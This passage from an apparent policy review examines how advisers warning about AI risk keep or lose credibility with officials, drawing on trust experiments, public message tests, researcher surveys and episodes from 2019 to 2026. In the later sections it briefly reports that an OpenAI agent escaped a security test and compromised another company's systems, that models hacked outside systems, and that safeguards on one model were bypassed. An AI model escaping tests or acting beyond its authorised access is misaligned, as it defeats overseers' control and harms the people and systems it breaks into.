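In the ninth study, when a danger did not occur, participants trusted the warner more and blamed them less if they had specified how likely it was. This is the best experimental support for the norm of calibration, since it suggests that if a decade passes without the danger occurring, advisers who warned of "a 5% chance" will keep more credibility than those who warned of "a serious danger".

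But an adviser can follow the norm for the wrong reason. If she drops extinction from a briefing because warning of a 2% risk will probably make her look foolish in ten years, she protects herself by withholding information the minister needs, and the minister faces the consequences if the danger is real. The first four studies suggest that this temptation is common and strongest for the gravest claims. This supports Soares's claim that advisers' reluctance is a poor guide to what officials ought to hear, even though officials may well punish the warning later.

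Other results in the series help explain why ControlAI's approach worked. People were much more willing to warn if others had already done so, and in a simulation one early warning could set off a cascade of others. García Martínez likewise found that the first parliamentary supporters were the hardest to win. People were also more willing to warn when they had objective evidence, which favours advisers who can point to a test result over those who rely on their own forecast.

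Caviola and colleagues propose systems that let experts warn anonymously while publishing their evidence and general expertise. This would make experts less afraid to give warnings, but officials could no longer check an expert's record.

All these participants reacted to imaginary cases, mostly as the person giving the warning. The local policymakers never judged an adviser whose warning had failed.

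### Evidence from weather, health and ordinary conversation

Research on confidence is partly consistent with the ninth study. *Speaker trustworthiness* (2023) reviews earlier experiments in which confident speakers lost more reputation than unconfident ones after making a false claim. Listeners considered whether a speaker's confidence had matched the accuracy of the claims, as well as how often the speaker had been right. This loss of reputation depends on somebody finding out that the claim was false. An adviser may therefore lose credibility years sooner for overstating next year's cyberattacks than for overstating the danger from superintelligence in 2040.

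*We Might Be Wrong, But We Think That Hedging Doesn't Protect Your Reputation* (2019) suggests the opposite. The two findings may be compatible if a vague "might" protects a speaker's reputation less than a stated likelihood does, but nobody has shown that this explains the difference. An adviser should state odds because they help the official decide, and treat any protection for her own reputation as a bonus.

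LeClerc and Joslyn had volunteers decide, over a series of simulated winter nights, whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a system that sometimes raised false alarms. According to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), their main practical finding was that people are more likely to trust and follow warnings that include a probability.

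This carries over to near-term claims about AI, such as the chance that a model will pass a particular hacking test by June, but poorly to claims about extinction. Someone salting roads learns by morning whether the forecast was right, and after many nights can check whether 30% forecasts come true about 30% of the time. An official who is given a probability of extinction gets no such practice, and the arithmetic of rare events means she could learn little from a run of years without a catastrophe.

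Health research also covers what happens when advisers change their minds. Public health agencies repeatedly revised their guidance during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes in COVID-19 guidance* (2021) found that drawing attention to such changes did harm, but that a short notice beforehand that guidance might change offset the harm. AI advisers often revise their timelines too, so this result is a reason to include a sentence such as "I expect to change this date as new models come out, possibly by several years" in the first briefing rather than waiting until the date changes. The comparison is imperfect because the study's participants were members of the public judging agencies, and an official may be less forgiving of a consultant.

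### Which messages move the public

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans over two days in October 2025, to learn which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time.

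The jobs theme scored highest, and the children theme also did very well, with the most consistent results across messages. Existential risk scored lowest. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, but came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues think people push away reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers that have no link to their own lives. The test didn't examine any of these explanations. It measured only how messages ranked against each other, and one theme has to come last even if all six persuade people, so it can't show that talk of extinction puts anyone off. Three messages are also a small sample of a theme, and mental health scored badly largely because of one message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real.

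A poll a year later found a different result. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report that about eight in ten US adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Public opinion may have shifted after the warnings of September 2026, but the questions also differed. The pollsters let people call both things important, while the message test made them choose. "Under human control" is also a much milder phrase than "extinction".

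Neither result is much evidence of whether officials will trust an adviser. Someone who signs a petition does so once and will probably never check whether the claim behind it came true, whereas an official may meet the same adviser for years. A warning that AI will eliminate half of office jobs by 2028 could lead many people to write to a minister and still ruin the reputation of whoever supplied the figure.

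Trippenbach and colleagues take extinction risk seriously and hope that worry about jobs and children will create demand for rules that reduce AI risks more widely. A campaign can honestly raise several dangers, but an adviser who mainly fears extinction and briefs a minister only on jobs runs the risk Soares describes.

### What AI researchers think

Officials who can't judge the danger for themselves usually ask what experts think. Two surveys from 2024 seem to give opposite answers.

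In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 survey responses collected in June and July 2024. The survey went to researchers who had recently published AI papers, including people who apply AI in other sciences and social scientists who study it. In response to the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs.

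That same year, AI Impacts, the research project Grace leads, surveyed researchers who had published at top AI venues (*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). Alexander (2026) reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that over half of them saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss of power for humanity. Seventy-two percent wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

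The two results are compatible because the open question measures people's main worry, while the probability question measures how likely they think one particular outcome is. A researcher who is nearly certain that AI will spread misinformation, and who gives extinction a 10% chance, can reasonably name misinformation as the main worry.

O'Donovan and colleagues go too far when they infer from researchers' answers that they tend to see AI as a normal technology rather than a potential superintelligence. Ranking another danger first doesn't mean dismissing this one. Their categories also separate related fears. A further 4% named alignment and control, and some of those people may have had a takeover in mind. Their criticism of the AI Impacts survey is fairer. They argue that asking researchers for a probability treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides their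 uncertainty. The survey question also combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, so it would be misleading to quote the answer as the chance that everyone dies.

Even one survey can produce several headline figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that in the 2023 round, the median answer to this question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the wording. An adviser could truthfully tell a minister "5%", "16%" or "about half of experts say at least one in ten", and each would leave her with a different impression.

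Wording affects forecast dates even more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that researchers' median forecast moved by more than 69 years when the question was about the full automation of labour instead of AI that can match people in most professions.

Survey results also depend on who answers. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered a close copy of the 2023 extinction question. Their median answer fell in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% for the AI researchers. People who attend such an event are unusually worried about AI risk. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* similarly objected that the organisers of that poll had chosen participants partly for their shared views and given them memos to read first.

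An adviser could report both 2024 surveys in a few lines:

In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe, permanent loss of human power. But in another survey of researchers that year, only 3% named existential risk as their biggest worry, and more named misuse or misinformation. Both surveys are two years old, and neither measures the true probability of such a catastrophe.

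Newer figures may be higher. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. But that question is about policy, and someone could favour that because of concerns about jobs or cyberattacks without expecting extinction.

### Officials' trust over time

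No experiment seems to have measured how officials' trust in an AI adviser changes over months or years as the adviser's claims turn out true or false. The nearest evidence is about officials' opinions of AI. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a majority of national security experts put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership. Mauro, in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, presents them as the people who "will actually make the calls", though they included former under secretaries and retired senior officers. The survey suggests that many of them would already be worried before an adviser gave a frank warning, but it doesn't show whether they would keep listening to her after one of her forecasts had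 failed.

An experiment could test how an adviser's wording affects trust. Researchers could give legislative aides short briefings on AI for a year, randomly assigning each aide to an adviser who states odds, one who warns in strong general terms, or one who hedges everything. The briefings would have to include claims that could be checked within the year, some of which would turn out to be wrong. At the end, researchers could give each aide a new claim and record whether the aide relied on it or paid someone to check it. The experiment would still test trust only on questions that can be answered quickly.

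## What happened after earlier warnings

Until someone runs an experiment on officials' trust, the best evidence is what happened after real warnings. Nobody can yet tell whether the gravest warnings were right, but enough time has passed to check some narrower ones, and a few officials have said publicly what they thought of them.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). These are moderate harms, and OpenAI presented its decision tentatively, calling it an experiment, saying it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and noting that other researchers could reproduce the model.

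OpenAI released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November. By then OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it said it could not be aware of every threat. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, but OpenAI knew of no one who had done so.

GPT-2 itself seems to have done little harm. OpenAI's warning came several generations of models too early, but it was right about the kind of harm. Even Marcus, who is skeptical of AI companies' claims, now lists cybercrime and misinformation among the immediate problems of language models.

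Critics still cite GPT-2 as the model that OpenAI called "too dangerous to release", a phrase that appears nowhere in its carefully hedged February 2019 statement. The publicity may have encouraged people to remember it that way. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that year that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". There is no sign that the episode did lasting damage to OpenAI's credibility with officials. Its chief executive was among the company heads who warned of extinction in 2023, and political leaders listened.

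### A search for failed predictions

In December 2024 the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a crying-wolf problem, because companies kept releasing new systems and the world had not ended. A few weeks later, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people worry about AI risk, searched for the failed predictions behind that charge.

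The writer found that none of several published accusations of alarmism cited a specific forecast of catastrophe that had since proved false. The famous warnings of 2023 contained no such forecast either. The open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models gave no date for a disaster. Geoffrey Hinton said that year that he expected smarter-than-human AI in five to 20 years, so his forecast cannot be proved wrong before 2043.

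The writer then asked for examples on Twitter, and the fairest criticism in the replies was about a proposed rule. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, classed models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ arithmetic operations as a possible existential risk if seriously misaligned. It wanted their developers to accept outside audits, and to pause or even withdraw any model that they could not prove "absolutely trustworthy". Llama 2-70B, which Meta had already released for anyone to download, took more than 10²³ operations to train and so fell in this class.

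The writer defends such proposals by saying that recommending a precaution differs from predicting a disaster. Grace's arithmetic supports this, since it can justify a precaution against an unlikely danger. But setting a threshold also involves a factual claim about which systems might be dangerous, and the writer agrees that the bottom of the range was too low. An official who had written 10²³ into law would have burdened many harmless models and had good reason to be annoyed with whoever suggested the number, even though no forecast had failed. An adviser could also use the distinction to avoid ever being wrong, by only proposing precautions.

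The search was informal. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the appeal, and the writer's followers mostly shared the writer's worries. The writer admits that the criteria were also strict, since a vague warning that frightened people and came to nothing would not count. One accusation that might have qualified was that StopAI, a civil resistance group, had once said on its website that every model above 10²³ operations risked causing extinction, and had later deleted the statement. The writer could not verify this but would not have been surprised if it were true. A search of public statements also could not find what advisers had told officials in private.

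The writer looked for historical support for the sceptics' common claim that people have always expected new technology to end the world, and mostly found smaller fears. Victorian doctors thought the jolting of trains might drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers feared overhead electric wires after several men died on them. Some people did think the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists explained why it would not, whereas many of the people worried about AI are themselves experts.

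Programmers spent years before January 2000 fixing the Y2K bug, a fault in how older software stored dates. When little went wrong, many people concluded that the warnings had been overblown. When officials prevent a problem by acting on a good warning, they may later be unable to tell that warning from a false alarm.

The writer also set a deadline, which few people in this dispute have done. If no AI capable of disempowering humanity has appeared by about 2035, the writer thinks it will be fair to say that the AI safety movement cried wolf.

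### "The Doomer narratives were wrong"

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after its chief executive, Sam Altman, boasted that it felt like a PhD-level expert in every subject. Many users thought it was a step backwards. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, declared, "The Doomer narratives were wrong." Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the notion of imminent AGI was "now effectively proven wrong", according to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*.

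Sacks's full post, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), makes a narrower argument than its most quoted line. He said the doomers had predicted a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model improves itself, leaves its rivals far behind and becomes a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he argued, the top models had similar scores and companies kept overtaking one another. He added that models still needed heavy prompting and constant checking, and that all of this could change.

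None of this proved the forecasts wrong, because the dates they gave had not yet arrived. The best known was *AI 2027*, a scenario published that April by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors. In it, AI companies automate their own research and superintelligence follows by the end of 2027. Closely matched models in 2025 were to be expected whether or not a take-off was coming. Any discredit from GPT-5 belonged to Altman, because he had made the promises.

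Kokotajlo called the two advisers' posts "deranged and/or dishonest". He told MIT Technology Review that the scenario's first page had given timelines somewhat longer than 2027, and that he and his co-authors had always expected critics to call them discredited in 2028. The caveat was honest, and it is unfair of critics to ignore it. But AI 2027 has the caveat on its first page and the date in its title, which many more people see. This is the mechanism behind Toner's worry about 2027. Forecasters who want people to judge them on a range of dates should put the range where people will remember it.

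Sacks and Krishnan used GPT-5 as an argument against the people giving warnings. It is harder to show that those people lost any trust as a result, because there is no sign that either man had relied on them before. Sacks's later attacks were about motives. In October he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*), meaning that the company was scaring governments into rules that hurt start-ups. In November he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025).

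Other policymakers may have been more persuadable. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* predicted that they would hear that AI progress was slowing and feel less urgency about preparing for transformative AI. Most of the people MIT Technology Review interviewed that autumn said their timelines had lengthened slightly. Calibrated forecasters should revise their timelines in response to new evidence, but opponents could also quote these revisions.

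Marcus's complaint is nearly the opposite of Sacks's, that too many people believed the talk of imminent AGI. In his view, it was "essentially free publicity" for AI companies, made them enormously rich on a promise they had not kept, and drew attention away from present harms such as deepfake pornography. This effect is hard to separate from that of the companies' own boasting, of which Altman's was typical. Marcus still does not want officials to relax, because he thinks even 10 or 20 years would be little time to prepare.

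Parts of Marcus's and Sacks's assessments of the technology are now out of date. Marcus wrote in 2025 that he was hard-pressed to name any domain in which language models truly acted without human intervention. By December 2026, two OpenAI models had broken into AISI's hardest test network with no human help, so Sacks's remark about heavy prompting is outdated too. His view of competition has held up better, since no company has yet pulled far ahead of the others. But close competition is not necessarily safe, and Soares sees the race as a large part of the danger.

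### A warning that Sacks believed

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos and said it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that only selected customers could use it. This was much like OpenAI's policy for GPT-2. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jack Clark, its policy chief, had co-written OpenAI's statement in 2019. Some people in the industry suspected a marketing ploy.

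Sacks, who had left the czar's post by then, said that whenever Anthropic scares people, one has to ask whether it is "part of their Chicken Little routine" (Boak and O'Brien, 2026, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*). But he thought the warning about hacking was "more on the real side" and told people to take it seriously, because a model that gets better at writing code also gets better at finding bugs, and then at combining them into an attack. Britain's AISI had also tested Mythos and found it a "step up" from earlier models.

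Anthropic had very little credibility with Sacks, but he took the warning seriously because it was specific and he could follow the reasoning. That is more encouraging for advisers who bring evidence about existing systems than for those who warn of extinction, because officials can check much less of a warning about extinction.

The White House also kept talking to Anthropic. Its chief of staff, Susie Wiles, arranged to meet Amodei two months after President Trump had said that the government "will not do business with them again!" The dispute was over how the military could use the company's models, so it is poor evidence of how alarmism affects credibility.

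Mythos also came up at the House roundtable on 16 April, where many members openly worried about it, according to the article from the Office of Rep. Min. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the invited experts whether, in the AI race, "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, doubted that Congress would act in time and imagined the house on fire in ten years. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, told them he did not think AI would kill everyone, but he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. Members of both parties were voicing versions of the warnings that two White House advisers had declared disproved eight months earlier.

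### What moved officials in the summer

In June the administration placed export controls on Anthropic's newest models. Sacks said that a "highly credible, trusted partner" of both the company and the government had found a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, the version for general use, and that Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Fortune (2026) traced the warning to Amazon. Anthropic said officials had not identified any specific concerns. Fortune (2026) reported that both models were available again by 1 July. By Sacks's account, officials acted on a narrow technical claim from a source they already trusted.

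In July OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had escaped from a security test and compromised another AI company's systems. Within days Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" to let federal officials order the shutdown of models that endanger lives or the economy. Six House members from both parties proposed mandatory security audits. Lieu's reason, quoted in Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026), was the problem of a model "that has gone rogue and escaped its guardrails".

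Lieu pointed to an event and did not cite any adviser's forecast. Years of warnings about loss of control may still have shaped how he understood the event, and his bill uses the phrase "loss-of-control scenario". The date of a politician's statement does not always show what led them to support a policy. Senator Mark Warner said the incident was "precisely why" the government needed to test powerful models, but he had proposed such testing before OpenAI disclosed the incident.

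The New York Times reported in September that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety concerns months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

### The September warnings and the charge of hype

Early that month a 27-year-old researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the company and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. If the true chance is only slightly above 10%, humanity will probably survive those ten years, and many people will say Hubinger raised a false alarm.

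The science writer Philip Ball was dismayed that journalists asked so little about where these claims came from. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate by promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and that reporters then assume the people who build AI must know best.

Alexander replied in October to a cruder charge, that companies talk about extinction to raise their share prices, distract from present harms or win rules that shut out competitors. Sacks had alleged something close to the last of these. Alexander points out that researchers outside the companies are worried too, though Hinton, whom he presents as independent of the big companies, worked at Google until 2023. He also notes that Amodei was debating the danger with Yudkowsky in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Coxon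 and others probably gave up shares worth millions of dollars when they left. Together, these facts are good evidence that the people giving warnings are sincere.

It does not answer Ball, who already grants that industry leaders "now seem to believe this myth themselves" and objects that sincere people who build a technology may have no special knowledge of whether it will end the human species. That is a fair reason not to take Hubinger's 10% on trust, but it is no reason to think the true figure is lower.

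Advisers can also lose a reader's trust through the sources they cite. *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators*, an October post on the political news site Talking Points Memo, accepted that the risks might be real and found a RAND report's recommendations sensible. But the report's footnotes led overwhelmingly to Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others in their circle, whose ethics and reasoning the writer distrusted. Although RAND had made no failed forecast, the writer no longer knew whether to believe its analysis. Advisers can reduce this problem by citing evidence from people outside that circle, such as AISI's test results.

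### The accord and the prime minister's statement

On 29 September Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", with outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary, though it leaves room for later laws.

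Basu reads the accord as Washington's response to an alarming run of safety failures, but the officials he quotes described it differently. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and promised the same day not to "stifle" the technology. Sacks said that, thanks to Trump, the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. In these remarks, neither man mentioned extinction or Coxon. The accord came about three weeks after Coxon's resignation, but its timing is also consistent with a response to a summer of hacking incidents, or with a push for American dominance in AI, which, Basu writes, Trump sees as central to his legacy.

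Prime Minister Andy Burnham came much closer to the campaigners' argument. On 30 November he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. Two months earlier the British government had refused to support ControlAI's bill to ban superintelligence, so it now shared much of the group's concern while rejecting its proposed ban. ControlAI's briefings and the September headlines may have contributed to that concern, but the government also had its own testers at AISI, who had spent the year revising their forecasts upwards.
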